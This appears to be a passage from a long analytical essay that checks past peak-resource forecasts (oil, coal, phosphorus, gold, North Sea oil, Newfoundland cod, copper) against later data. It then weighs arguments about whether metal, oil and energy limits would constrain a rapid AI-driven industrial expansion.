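World oil output fell in 2026 because of a war, though a chart ending this year could suggest that 2025 was the peak. Gulf News' *Middle East crisis poses unprecedented threat to global energy security* recounts that the United States and Israel bombed Iran in February, and Iran responded by blockading the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil shipments.

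World supply was down by 16 million barrels a day at the worst point, according to *Global oil demand to fall by 2.7 mln bpd in 2026* (2026), a report on IEA figures by the Russian state news agency TASS. Supply would take almost three years to decline that much if investment stopped everywhere. Trend's *IEA forecasts global oil demand rise by 2 million barrels in 2027* (2026) reports that supply from March to September averaged eight million barrels a day less than a year earlier, but that the gap had narrowed to 2.9 million by October.

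The speed of the recovery is good evidence that depletion did not cause the drop. Output rose by 5.3 million barrels a day in two months, which worn-out fields cannot do. The IEA expects world supply to average 108.1 million barrels a day in 2027, according to WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026). That would be a record, though attacks on tankers could still prevent it. Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026) puts the cumulative loss at 2.8 billion barrels by November. Most of that oil is still in the ground, so if anything the war delays depletion slightly.

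Sanctions and bad management can reduce output for much longer. Venezuela claims the world's largest oil reserves, yet its output fell from about three million barrels a day in the late 1990s to about half a million in 2020. The state oil company had lost much of its skilled staff and neglected its equipment, and American sanctions then cut off customers and finance.

The war also gives some idea of what a sudden shortage does. North Sea crude reached $136 a barrel in early October and had fallen to about $93 by mid-November, according to Financial Express' *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus* (2026). European diesel was still 77% more expensive than before the war. Some countries ran short of fuel, and the IEA expects world demand to fall by 2.7 million barrels a day over the year, or a little under 3%. Yet the agency's director, Fatih Birol, said the world economy was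 showing considerable resilience.

This is mildly reassuring about a decline caused by depletion, which would be far slower. But countries got through 2026 partly by drawing on stocks, which fell by 462 million barrels, and releasing emergency reserves. Stocks can cover a loss for some months, but they would run out if the loss kept growing every year.

### From peak supply to peak demand

Since the 2014 surplus, most discussion of peak oil has been about demand. Demand would peak when drivers, airlines and chemical companies began to want less oil, probably because they had switched to electricity or used fuel more efficiently. Producers would then leave some of the oil in the ground, as happened with British coal and mercury.

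Some forecasts of peak demand have also been premature. BP published three scenarios in 2020, when the pandemic had cut oil use sharply. In two of them, demand never returned to its 2019 level, but actual demand passed that level within a few years.

The IEA has changed its position more than once. All three scenarios in its 2024 outlook had demand peaking before 2030. The agency then revived a scenario based only on policies already in place, in which demand rises from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 113 million in 2050 (Argus Media, *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario*, 2025). The 2026 outlook keeps this scenario alongside a middle one, which adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet brought into force. Evans reports in *IEA* (Carbon Brief, 2026) that the main scenarios changed little from 2025 to 2026 despite the war.

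In the middle scenario, demand peaks around 2030 and is just over 101 million barrels a day in 2035. This year the IEA added a case in which governments respond to the war by speeding up electrification. In that case, demand falls to 97 million barrels a day in 2035 and 85 million in 2050. Electric vehicles alone replace more than 11 million barrels a day.

OPEC's latest outlook forecasts no peak in oil demand by 2050. Demand grows from 105.1 million barrels a day in 2025 to 113.3 million in 2030 and 124 million in 2050, according to The Straits Times' *OPEC sticks to robust oil demand outlook, sees no peak to 2050* (2026). In another OPEC scenario, where new energy technology spreads faster, demand peaks after 2035 and is below 107 million barrels a day in 2050, according to TRT Haber's *OPEC, küresel enerji tüketiminin 2050'de yüzde 23 artmasını bekliyor*.

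| Forecast | Peak in demand | Demand in 2035 | Demand in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, existing policies only (2025 edition) | None by 2050 | 105 | 113 |
| IEA, middle scenario (2026) | Around 2030 | just over 101 | not given |
| IEA, stronger response to the war (2026) | not given | 97 | 85 |
| OPEC, main forecast (2026) | None by 2050 | not given | 124 |
| OPEC, faster spread of technology (2026) | After 2035 | not given | below 107 |

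The figures are in millions of barrels a day and are not quite comparable, mainly because the IEA's outlook excludes biofuels from oil demand. Both organisations have a stake in oil demand. OPEC's members depend largely on oil revenue and want companies to keep investing, while the IEA's members are mostly importers that would gain from using less oil.

OPEC thinks American tight oil production probably peaked in 2025 at just over nine million barrels a day. Total US crude output set a weekly record in November, but that total includes conventional oil from Alaska and the Gulf of Mexico, so it doesn't refute the claim. Tight oil production has recovered from one earlier fall, after 2015, and the high prices of 2026 have given drillers a reason to try to raise output again.

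If world oil output does peak around 2030, supporters of Hubbert and of electric cars may both claim to have predicted it. The price of oil should help show which explanation is right, as the price of mercury did, because a shortage raises prices and a fall in demand lowers them. The evidence could still be mixed, because a supply crisis can also persuade people to give up oil, and the IEA assumes in its new case that the war will do this.

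## Later peak forecasts for coal, phosphorus and metals, and declines that did happen

Analysts expected other materials besides oil to peak early in this century. By 2010 they had applied Hubbert's curve to coal, phosphate rock and several metals, and some of those forecasts can now be checked against fifteen years of production data. A few resources did go into lasting decline, including North Sea oil and the cod off Newfoundland.

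### Coal

Patzek and Croft (2010), in *A global coal production forecast with multi-Hubbert cycle analysis*, forecast that output from the world's existing coalfields would peak in about 2011 at 160 exajoules a year, then fall to its 1990 level by 2037 and to half its peak by 2047. They wrote that if they were right, "major restructuring and shrinking of the global economy" would follow.

Patzek and Croft used least squares to fit bell curves to each large producer's past coal output, adding a curve wherever a new group of mines had opened. The sum of the curves was their world forecast. They did not use reserve estimates, which they thought governments had inflated. They argued that the output of many independent mines must add up to a bell shape, an argument Brandt had rejected for oil.

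They admitted that this method almost always underestimates production, since past output gives no information about undeveloped coalfields. As a check, they added 125 billion tonnes from Alaska and the Russian Far East, which slowed the decline but did not reverse it. Many large new mines would have had to open within about five years to prevent the decline, which they considered unlikely. The world was then mining about 7 billion tons a year, and Patzek told The New York Times that 8 billion was "a dream". In May 2011, *coal production revisited again* (Patzek, 2011) declared that the peak had arrived.

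World coal output was 9.1 billion tonnes in 2025, close to the record, according to the IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026). The agency expects output to fall by 0.7% in 2026 and recover slightly in 2027. It attributes the fall mainly to government restrictions on mining and to large stockpiles, which a shortage would have shrunk.

The forecast peak was less accurate than it looks when measured in energy. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* gives a record coal supply of 166 exajoules in 2025, only slightly more than the forecast maximum, but Patzek and Croft assumed more energy per tonne than these statistics use. On their assumptions, 9.1 billion tonnes of coal would contain roughly 200 exajoules. If output had fallen by 2% a year from 2011, the average rate of decline they gave for emissions from coal, it would have been about 120 exajoules in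 2025.

| Producer | Forecast peak | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2011 | 4.71 billion tonnes in 2025, more than in 2024 |
| India | 2011 | About 1.1 billion tonnes in 2025, roughly double the 2011 level |
| Indonesia | 2012 | Record output in 2024 |
| United States | 2015 | Peaked in 2008 and has since fallen by about half |

The curves had fitted past production almost perfectly, scoring 0.9992 for India and 0.9983 for China on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Many smooth curves would have scored nearly as well, because the scores were based on cumulative output, which never falls and changes little from one year to the next. Production in both countries was also still growing quickly, so the height of their peaks was largely a guess, as it was in Hubbert's forecast for world oil.

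American coal production did decline earlier than forecast, but mainly because power companies switched to cheap shale gas, so the decline gives little support to the mechanism Patzek and Croft proposed. Their world forecast was wrong about the date of the peak and its consequence. It is too early to judge their estimate of all the coal that will ever be mined.

### Phosphorus

A phosphorus shortage would be more serious than a coal shortage, because crops cannot grow without phosphorus and no other element can replace it. Farmers get most of it from phosphate rock. In 2008 the price of the rock jumped from $50 to $350 a tonne in 14 months. Cordell, Drangert and White (2009) warned in *The story of phosphorus* that the reserves might be gone in 50 to 100 years, and expected output to peak in about 2033.

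Unlike Patzek and Croft, they used reserves to fix the area under the curve. SSWM's *peak phosphorus*, a page from an online guide to sanitation and water management, gives their inputs. Reserves contained 2,358 million tonnes of phosphorus, and adding what miners had already extracted brought the total to 3,212 million. The bell curve with that area that best fitted past output reached a maximum of 28 million tonnes a year. (SSWM dates this maximum to 2034, a year later than the usual figure.)

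In 2007, Déry and Anderson fitted a curve to past phosphate output, without using reserve estimates, and concluded that output had peaked in 1988. Output did fall after 1988, but this was because the Soviet Union collapsed and western European farmers needed less fertiliser. It later recovered, and by 2024 mines were producing about 240 million tonnes of phosphate rock a year, far more than in 1988.

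A new estimate of phosphate reserves soon raised a different problem for the 2033 forecast. *World Phosphate Rock Reserves and Resources* (Van Kauwenbergh, 2010), a study for the International Fertilizer Development Center, estimated reserves at 60 billion tonnes of rock, while the USGS had been reporting 16 billion. The USGS largely accepted the new estimate and raised its own figure to 65 billion within a year.

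Miners extracted about 20 million tonnes of phosphorus in 2007. If output grows by 2% a year, a rough calculation shows that half of the originally estimated total will be gone by about 2035, close to the published peak date. With 60 billion tonnes of rock, the total rises to about 8.7 billion tonnes of phosphorus, and the halfway point moves to about 2082.

Cordell and White (2011), in *Peak Phosphorus*, point out that most of the increase in reserves was in Morocco, where the estimate rose from 5.6 to 51 billion tonnes based on studies from 1989 and 1998. The new reserves did not come from new discoveries. Without Morocco's increase, the world total would be 14.6 billion tonnes, slightly less than before. Edixhoven, Gupta and Savenije, in *Recent revisions of phosphate rock reserves and resources*, conclude that the new figure is probably inflated. Van Kauwenbergh appears to have simply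 relabelled resources as reserves for three of Morocco's four main deposits. The old estimate may still have been too low, so the phosphorus forecast is hard to judge on quantity.

The forecast maximum already looks too low. USGS's *Phosphate Rock* (2026) puts world mine capacity in 2025 at 63.7 million tonnes of phosphorus pentoxide, the compound in which the industry measures its output, and projects 71.7 million by 2029. Phosphorus makes up 44% of that compound by weight, so these figures equal about 28 million and 31.5 million tonnes of phosphorus. Mines do not always run at full capacity, but companies would be unlikely to expand them if they expected to have less rock to sell in a few years.

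White objects that critics confuse a peak with the year phosphorus runs out. In Resilience's *Peak phosphorus still a threat to food security, despite new report*, he defines the peak as the point when costs and energy needs stop output from keeping up with demand, long before the reserves are gone. That is a fair correction, and the date he and Cordell gave is still seven years away. But they also found that 80% of the phosphorus in mined rock never reaches the food people eat. Much of it ends up in manure, soil and waste, and recovering some of it would become worthwhile if the rock became expensive, which suggests how farmers could cope.

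### Gold

In November 2009 Aaron Regent, the president of Barrick Gold, then the largest gold producer, said there was a strong case that the world had already reached "peak gold". Output had been falling for most of the decade, and the average ore grade in the United States, Canada and Australia had dropped from about 12 grams per tonne in 1950 to about 3.

World gold mine output rose from about 2,450 tonnes in 2009 to about 3,300 tonnes in 2024, according to USGS figures. The price of gold roughly doubled over the same period, which made poorer ore worth mining. Gold was becoming harder to extract, as Regent said, but output had not peaked.

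Part of his case was South African gold production, which declined and has not recovered. The country produced about 1,000 tonnes in 1970, roughly two-thirds of the world total, and now produces about 100. Its miners had to follow the ore several kilometres underground, where the work is slow, hot and dangerous. Companies found it cheaper to open mines in other countries, so world output rose while South Africa's fell.

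### North Sea oil

British oil output, nearly all of it from the North Sea, peaked at 137 million tonnes in 1999 and had fallen to about 31 million by 2024. Campbell and Laherrère correctly forecast the date of the peak, but only a year in advance. They had good data, since companies had been drilling in the North Sea for more than 30 years and had found most of the large fields early.

British oil output had also peaked in 1985 and then fallen by more than a quarter by 1991, partly because companies closed platforms for safety work after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A forecaster at the time could easily have mistaken this decline for a permanent one, but new fields then raised output above its old record.

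High prices did not produce another recovery of that size after 1999. Companies spent record sums in British waters while oil cost about $110 a barrel, but output in 2014 was only 40 million tonnes. The new fields raised it to 52 million by 2019, after which it fell again. A windfall tax introduced in 2022 and limits on new licences have since discouraged investment, but they cannot have caused most of the decline, because output had already fallen by 71% before 2015.

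Large oil fields can still be found in well-explored regions. Norway's crude output fell by half between 2001 and 2013, but in 2010 companies discovered Johan Sverdrup, one of the largest fields ever found in Norwegian waters, in an area they had been exploring since the 1960s. The field has at times produced more than 700,000 barrels a day, and Norwegian output has partly recovered, though it is still far below its peak.

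Britain had become a net importer of oil by the mid-2000s. The government lost tax revenue and Aberdeen lost jobs, but drivers could still buy petrol at the world price because imports replaced the lost North Sea output.

### Newfoundland cod

For centuries fishermen caught cod off Newfoundland and Labrador without obviously reducing the stock. In the 1950s and 1960s, factory trawlers arrived from Europe, and the catch rose to about 810,000 tonnes in 1968 before falling to less than 140,000 tonnes in 1978. By then Canada had claimed control of the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast and excluded most foreign ships. The catch recovered to about 250,000 tonnes a year in the 1980s, most of it taken by Canadian boats.

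The stock then collapsed, and in July 1992 the government closed the fishery. Some 30,000 people lost their jobs. Officials expected the closure to last two years, but it lasted until 2024, when they allowed a catch of 18,000 tonnes, or about 2% of the 1968 catch.

Some people saw signs of the collapse years earlier. Inshore fishermen, who used small boats near the coast, complained in the mid-1980s that their catches were shrinking, and in 1986 biologists working for them argued that the government was overestimating the stock. Government scientists reached the same conclusion in 1989 and advised cutting the quota to 125,000 tonnes, but ministers, worried about jobs, set it at 235,000.

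The government had misjudged the cod stock partly because it relied on the trawlers' catches. Cod gather in dense shoals, which trawlers with sonar could still find when few were left, so the catch per hour of trawling stayed high while the stock shrank. Barnett and Morse's figures for extraction costs can mislead in the same way.

A simple model shows how quickly a breeding stock can collapse. If N is the stock in tonnes, K is the largest stock the sea can support, r is the growth rate when fish are few, and H is the yearly catch, then

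dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − H

The first term is the logistic equation that Hubbert used for oil, and here it describes how fast the fish replace themselves. Growth peaks at rK/4, when the stock is at half its maximum. If the catch stays above that rate, the stock must eventually disappear.

Suppose K is 2 million tonnes and r is 30% a year. Fishermen can then take at most 150,000 tonnes a year without shrinking the stock. If they take 200,000 from a stock of 1 million, the stock falls by only about 50,000 tonnes in the first year, which a survey could easily miss. But a smaller stock produces fewer young, so the decline accelerates. The stock halves in about eight years and is gone about four years later.

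Most researchers agree that heavy fishing was a major cause of the cod collapse. The water was also unusually cold around 1990, and capelin, a small fish that cod eat, became scarce. Researchers still disagree about how much these changes contributed to the collapse and to the slow recovery afterwards.

### Why these declines lasted

The declines in North Sea oil and South African gold were regional. Once companies have explored a region thoroughly, the next large deposit is probably somewhere else. The price of oil also depends on the world market, so it barely responded when British output fell, and companies had no special reason to spend more on the North Sea than on Brazil or Texas. Pennsylvania's oil fields had declined in much the same way while drillers were finding more oil in other states.

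Lasting regional declines are weak evidence of a coming world decline, because they lasted partly since the material was available elsewhere. The world as a whole cannot import, so a global shortage would raise the price until buyers used less or producers supplied more, as eventually happened with oil after 2004.

Cod differed from both because a higher price could not rebuild the stock. A high copper price adds to reserves, but a high cod price encourages fishermen to catch the remaining cod, including fish that would have bred. Only fewer boats or a lower quota could have helped, and no individual fisherman gained from leaving fish for others to catch. The economists' case for optimism about minerals applies to a fish stock like this only if someone owns it or limits the catch.

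The consequences were also mostly local. Shoppers bought cod from the Barents Sea or other white fish instead. Newfoundland's boats turned to crab and shrimp, which had become more plentiful, and within about a decade their total catch was worth more than before the closure. Still, many people left the island's fishing villages for good.

### Copper forecasts to check later

Two recent copper forecasts give a quantity and a date, so readers will be able to check them. The IEA's May 2025 outlook for critical minerals projected that existing and announced mines would supply 30% less copper in 2035 than the world would need under present policies. *Copper in the Age of AI*, published by the data company S&P Global in January 2026, forecast that demand would grow from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, and that supply would fall 10 million tonnes short without a large expansion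 of mining and recycling.

| Forecast | Shortfall | Year | Main cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 | 30% of copper needed | 2035 | Slow development of mines, with falling ore grades |
| S&P Global, 2026 | 10 million tonnes | 2040 | Slow development of mines, with rising costs |

Both organisations mainly predict that copper supply will lag behind demand, because a new mine takes about 17 years on average to go from discovery to production. Neither expects the world to run out of copper. Depletion plays some part, since ore grades are falling at many old mines, but the USGS estimates that 5 billion tonnes remain in the ground, enough to meet demand at the level forecast for 2040 for more than a century.

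A list of announced mines resembles a reserve figure. Companies seldom announce a mine 15 years before they need it, so the list will nearly always look too short for later years. The IEA's figure is best read as the amount of copper that companies have not yet arranged to supply.

S&P Global has also changed its forecast. In 2022 it expected demand to reach about 50 million tonnes by 2035, with a shortfall of up to 9.9 million. In 2026 it forecast lower demand for a later year, but a shortfall of almost the same size.

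Buyers cannot use more copper than is supplied, so if supply falls short, the price will rise until some of them give up or switch to aluminium. The fairest test of the forecast shortfalls is therefore to check both output and price in the year named. If the world uses about 32 million tonnes in 2040 at a much higher real price than today's, S&P Global will have been right. If it uses that amount at a low price, demand will have been weaker than forecast. If it uses 42 million tonnes, companies will have built the mines and recycling plants in time.

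## Arguments about material limits in an AI-driven expansion

The copper forecasts for 2035 and 2040 are based on the world economy growing at roughly its usual pace. Some people who study AI think the economy could grow many times faster, and a few have tried to estimate whether there would be enough metal and energy. They mostly expect there to be enough metal but not enough oil.

### Robots that build robots

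*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) argues that once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, robots could build the factories that make more robots. The paper, a self-described rough research note, estimates the doubling time in two ways.

In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment they owned. By one estimate, if all of that value went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI would make the same factories two to four times as productive, which would shorten the doubling time to a year or less.

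The other estimate starts with a single robot. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that matched the best human workers and ran day and night might do six times as much work and cost $100,000 to build, so it would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would need new factories, and building those quickly is expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to one or two years. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost. They trust this method less. Their main text gives a doubling time of about a year, while an appendix gives "a few years", so the figure is only a rough guide.

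Both calculations use present prices rather than quantities such as tonnes of metal or barrels of oil. They therefore include the cost of materials at the present scale of mining, but not the higher cost of mining poorer deposits. Davidson and Hadshar set resource limits aside for simplicity. In a footnote, they guess that resources will not be a bottleneck, but call this an important question for further research.

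### How fast capital can reproduce itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, and that mineral scarcity would not stop it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work people do.) The full calculation is in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of a series he published earlier in 2026.

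Binder starts with input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The American tables for 2017 cover about 400 industries. Other official figures show how much capital each industry holds, in buildings and machines, and how quickly it wears out. If people consume nothing and all output goes back into production, then

x = Ax + Dx + K·(dx/dt)

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. Ax is what the industries use up as inputs, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and K gives the capital each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. The economy grows fastest in the long run when every industry grows at the same rate, g, so that dx/dt = gx. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest possible g and the mix of industries that achieves it.

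With only one industry, the equation becomes

g = (1 − a)/k − d

where a is the value of inputs used up per dollar of output, k is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. As an invented example, let a be $0.50, k be $0.75 and d be 8%. Then g is 0.587, and output doubles every 1.18 years.

Poorer deposits raise k because a mine that has to process twice as much rock for each tonne of copper needs about twice as many trucks and mills. If mining accounts for 4% of the capital in the example and then needs twice as much, k rises to $0.78 and g falls to 0.561. This adds only about three weeks to the doubling time, because mining is a small part of the economy.

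The table shows Binder's results as he adds each cost. He assumes that factories run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic stoppages for maintenance.

| Costs included so far | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| None, with free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Twice as much capital in mining and drilling | 0.70 | 1.0 |
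| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Some output consumed by people | 0.32 | 2.2 |

A continuous rate of 0.59 means that output grows by about 80% a year. The economy could not reach this long-run rate at once. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output now but 17% in the fastest-growing mix, and industry would need several years to make that shift. Binder expects electricity output to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

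*The AI Industrial Explosion* probably underestimates how long new mines take to start producing. It assumes an average delay of six months between spending on buildings and other structures and the first output, in every industry. A new mine takes 17 years on average. Much of that time is spent on exploration, planning and permits, which AI and looser rules might shorten, but the model does not include those steps.

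### Metals from poorer ore

Binder considers copper the most important constraint among the metals that industry uses in bulk. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so he assumes that doubling the economy's capital means doubling total extraction, from 800 million to 1,600 million tonnes. Mined ore now averages about 0.5% copper. He estimates that companies would have to accept ore of 0.37% if the economy were twice its present size, 0.25% at five times and 0.15% at ten times.

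He then assumes that the capital needed per tonne is inversely proportional to the grade, so halving the grade doubles the capital. The table gives his estimates for several metals, with today's capital per tonne set to 1. The estimates leave out better technology, substitutes and seabed mining.

| Metal | Economy 2 times today's | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
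| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Dysprosium, a rare earth used in strong magnets, occurs mixed with other rare earths, so to get enough of it, miners would have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in unwanted metals. Mines produce only seven or eight tonnes of iridium a year. One type of equipment for making hydrogen needs iridium, but another does not.

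Binder estimates that more expensive metals would lower the growth rate of 0.79 per year by only about 0.02, which would add about eight days to the doubling time of 0.88 years. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital per tonne, the rate would fall only to 0.75.

Judging by the past, these costs look too high because they assume unchanging technology. Crawford reports that miners now dig 16 times as much rock for each tonne of copper as they did in 1900, but have also become about 16 times as efficient, so the price has stayed roughly flat. But that improvement took more than a century, and an economy growing at 0.59 a year would be ten times as large in about four years.

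The copper estimate for an economy ten times today's size is the weakest. By Binder's rule, such an economy would require 8 billion tonnes in total, but the USGS estimates only 5.6 billion, including copper already mined. Binder writes that total extraction would exceed 5 billion tonnes and accepts that his extrapolation probably breaks down at this point.

Mining would then approach what geologists call the mineralogical barrier, at a grade of about 0.1%. In richer ore, copper forms separate mineral grains, which mills can sort from the rest of the rock. In poorer rock, the copper atoms are inside ordinary minerals, so the whole rock has to be broken down chemically, which could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. One commenter on Binder's post calculated that extracting the present output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces.

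Binder expects aluminium to replace copper long before this. An aluminium wire needs 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Motors wound with aluminium are about 30% larger. Substitution is a good answer for copper, but the model does not allow one material to replace another. In the model, a metal can become more expensive, but companies can always get more of it at some price.

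Binder acknowledges that the size of the whole economy is also a rough guide to metal demand. In his fastest-growing mix, metal production takes up 11 times its present share of output, so an automated economy could need far more metal than today's economy for the same total output. But it could start small and double several times before it matched today's industry.

In World3, too, capital builds more capital, and mines need more of it as resources are depleted. In the simplified version of World3 given earlier, growth stops when mining needs about 12 times as much capital for each unit of industrial output. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the economy still grows at 0.166 a year, doubling about every four years, when all mining and drilling is 20 times as demanding. The main difference is that people in World3 consume much of what industry produces, while the economy in Binder's model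 reinvests everything.

### Oil and the switch to electricity

Oil is a greater problem than metal because burning it uses it up. Binder estimates that the world has extracted 1,572 billion barrels and that another 1,500 billion are recoverable. He attributes about 500 billion of the barrels used so far to constructing the buildings and equipment that now exist. Doubling those buildings and equipment would take the same amount again, plus fuel for transport and other uses during construction, for a total of 700 billion to 1,000 billion barrels.

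An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels of oil, more than Binder estimates is left. He concludes that oil could not supply such an economy with current technology. Heating oil shale to produce oil might add 1,000 to 1,500 billion barrels, but at great expense. Earlier estimates of recoverable oil have usually proved too low, but the amount left would have to be roughly twice Binder's estimate to support a fivefold expansion.

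Companies could also make liquid fuel from natural gas or coal, as Bosch's company did, and one commenter on Binder's post raised this possibility. Binder estimates that the world has used only about 16% of its recoverable gas and has enough coal for every size of economy he considers. He regards the climate as the real limit on burning coal.

Binder therefore asks how fast the economy could grow if electricity replaced fossil fuels. He assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, because electric motors waste less energy than combustion engines. The next table uses projected costs for 2030 and leaves out construction delays.

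| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at present costs | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Nuclear power | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 |

These results suggest that the main figure of 0.59 is too high for an economy without fossil fuels. Binder meant the doubled cost of mining and drilling to cover the switch to electricity, but his separate calculations for nuclear and solar power give lower rates even before accounting for delays. If delays reduced those rates by about a sixth, as they do in the main calculation, output would double every 1.6 to 1.8 years. Binder's later article similarly gives doubling times "closer to two years than one".

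A commenter pointed out that four hours of batteries would not keep factories running through a long spell of cloudy weather. Binder agreed and said he discusses storage in a later part of the series.

A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note raised a different problem with solar power, citing a review that found panels take one to four years to generate the energy needed to make them. If that time is T years, solar capacity can grow at a rate of at most 1/T, even if all its output goes to making more panels. At a growth rate of 0.45 a year, making new panels would take 45% of all solar output if T were one year and 90% if it were two, which would leave very little energy for making steel or running robots. Another commenter replied that T could fall a long way, since some plants that live on sunlight double in a few days.

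### The case for a material limit

Critics have raised several serious objections, though none comes with a calculation as detailed as Binder's. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* includes the claim that there aren't enough resources "of the kind that we are currently using" to produce 30 times today's gross domestic product. At a growth rate of 0.59, output would be 30 times as large in about six years. The article also argues that much higher growth rates are doubtful because rich economies already find it hard to grow by 3% a year.

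Binder's figures partly support the claim about resources. There is too little oil for an economy even five times as large and, on present estimates, too little copper for one ten times as large if machines each keep using as much copper as they do now. The disagreement is about how quickly industry could switch to other resources. The Foundation for American Innovation's article itself expects AI to accelerate science and technology, which would help industry make that switch. The article's point about 3% growth is less convincing, because Binder attributes slow growth mainly to a limited supply of workers, and an automated economy could build its own workers.

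In an interview on the podcast Power Struggle, the essayist Craig Tindale argues that AI, electrification and military rearmament are now creating new demand for metals at the same time, a combination he considers unprecedented. If he is right, robot builders would have to compete with power companies and armies for metals from the start.

Some readers of Davidson and Hadshar's note objected that robots cannot make factories out of nothing, and that cheap labour would make land, energy and raw materials more valuable and send their prices soaring. One of the two replied that the calculation partly allows for this, since it assumes the world's capital is used only to mine materials and build more capital. This answers the complaint that the materials come free, but it does not show that their prices would stay near present levels, a claim for which the reply relied on past experience.

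Economists would ask how easily capital can replace materials. If output is Y = K^0.95 × M^0.05, where K is capital and M is a fixed supply of materials that accounts for 5% of all income, a tenfold increase in capital lowers output per unit of capital by only 11%, so growth barely slows. At the other extreme, every machine needs a set amount of a material that nothing can replace, so output can't grow once the whole supply is in use, however little the material cost before. Davidson and Hadshar's side accepted that materials are probably harder to replace than the formula implies, but expected a growing economy to spend part of its output on obtaining more materials.

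Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* raised the same question in 2023, before Binder's work. It introduced a review of the arguments for and against growth ten times faster than today's, and listed constraints on other inputs among the possible obstacles, alongside regulation and the difficulty of developing the AI. The review tentatively judged the strength of each argument but did not estimate its effect on the growth rate.

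Energy could set a firmer limit than metal because industry turns nearly all the energy it uses into heat. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to be the final limit on the number of robots, and think world energy use could rise 1,000 to 10,000 times first. A rough calculation suggests a lower limit for nuclear and fossil energy. The world uses about 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. A hundredfold increase would add about 4 watts per square metre, which is roughly the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If energy use grew as fast as output, at a rate of 0.59 a year, it could reach that level in eight years. Solar panels would add less heat, since much of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway.

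These objections make it doubtful that output could keep doubling every year for a decade with today's materials and methods, but none of them shows that growth would stop after one or two doublings. Forethought, the research organisation that published Davidson and Hadshar's note, interviewed Binder in July 2026 and summarised him as saying that raw-material scarcity "isn't a hard barrier". This is easier to defend than a claim that scarcity would have no effect. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown such an expansion to be possible, but thinks Binder's calculations are very weak evidence of how likely it is.

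### The shortages of 2026

The AI industry reported shortages in 2026, notably of memory chips and electric power, but the world had not run short of ore. Chips are mostly silicon, which makes up 27% of the Earth's crust. The shortages arose because manufacturers could not build enough chip factories in time and data centres had to wait for generators, transformers and grid connections.

Such shortages can still slow an expansion. A commenter on Binder's post suggested that the most advanced chip factories could be the main bottleneck because they are complex and slow to build. Binder was sceptical, since chips account for a small share of the capital in his model, but he said he had not studied the question in detail. He also admitted that a bottleneck inside a larger industry might not show up in his tables. A scarce metal could be missed in the same way, because its cost may be tiny compared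 with the value of the machines that need it.

### Past failures as evidence

Binder bases his case on geology and industrial statistics. Davidson and Hadshar rely more on history. They write that resource bottlenecks "have never capped GDP growth" because people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes and improved mining. They add that claims of such a bottleneck "have often been wrong historically and should be treated with suspicion", and as examples they link to encyclopaedia articles on peak oil and *The Population Bomb*.

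Crawford also argues from past failures, though he is writing about economic growth in general, not robots. After describing Jevons's fears about coal, the early oil warnings and *The Limits to Growth*, he concludes that there are "many orders of magnitude left to grow". He also cites deposits of iron, copper, aluminium, nickel and lithium that equal nearly 100 times present annual use or more. This static index assumes constant use, so it would greatly overstate how long the deposits would last if output doubled every year or two.

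Peak oil is a mixed example for Davidson and Hadshar, since conventional crude output did stop growing at about the time Campbell and Laherrère expected. Davidson and Hadshar's claim that resources have never capped growth also doesn't address how often resources have slowed it, as expensive oil did in 2008.

One reader questioned the historical claim, noting that a shortage of good land probably did hold back growth for most of history. Davidson and Hadshar's side replied that society has spent only a small part of its income on raw materials for the past few hundred years, so raw materials cannot have been a major bottleneck in that time. They added that anyone who expects a bottleneck now should explain why fast growth would create one.

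To judge how much the record can prove, the reader estimated that the world economy has grown 10,000 to 100,000 times larger over the past 10,000 years. Given that history, the reader would be surprised if resources became a bottleneck during the next tenfold increase. The reader thought a bottleneck during the next thousandfold increase was less likely than not, but would not be particularly surprised by one.

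## How far the record applies when output doubles every year or two

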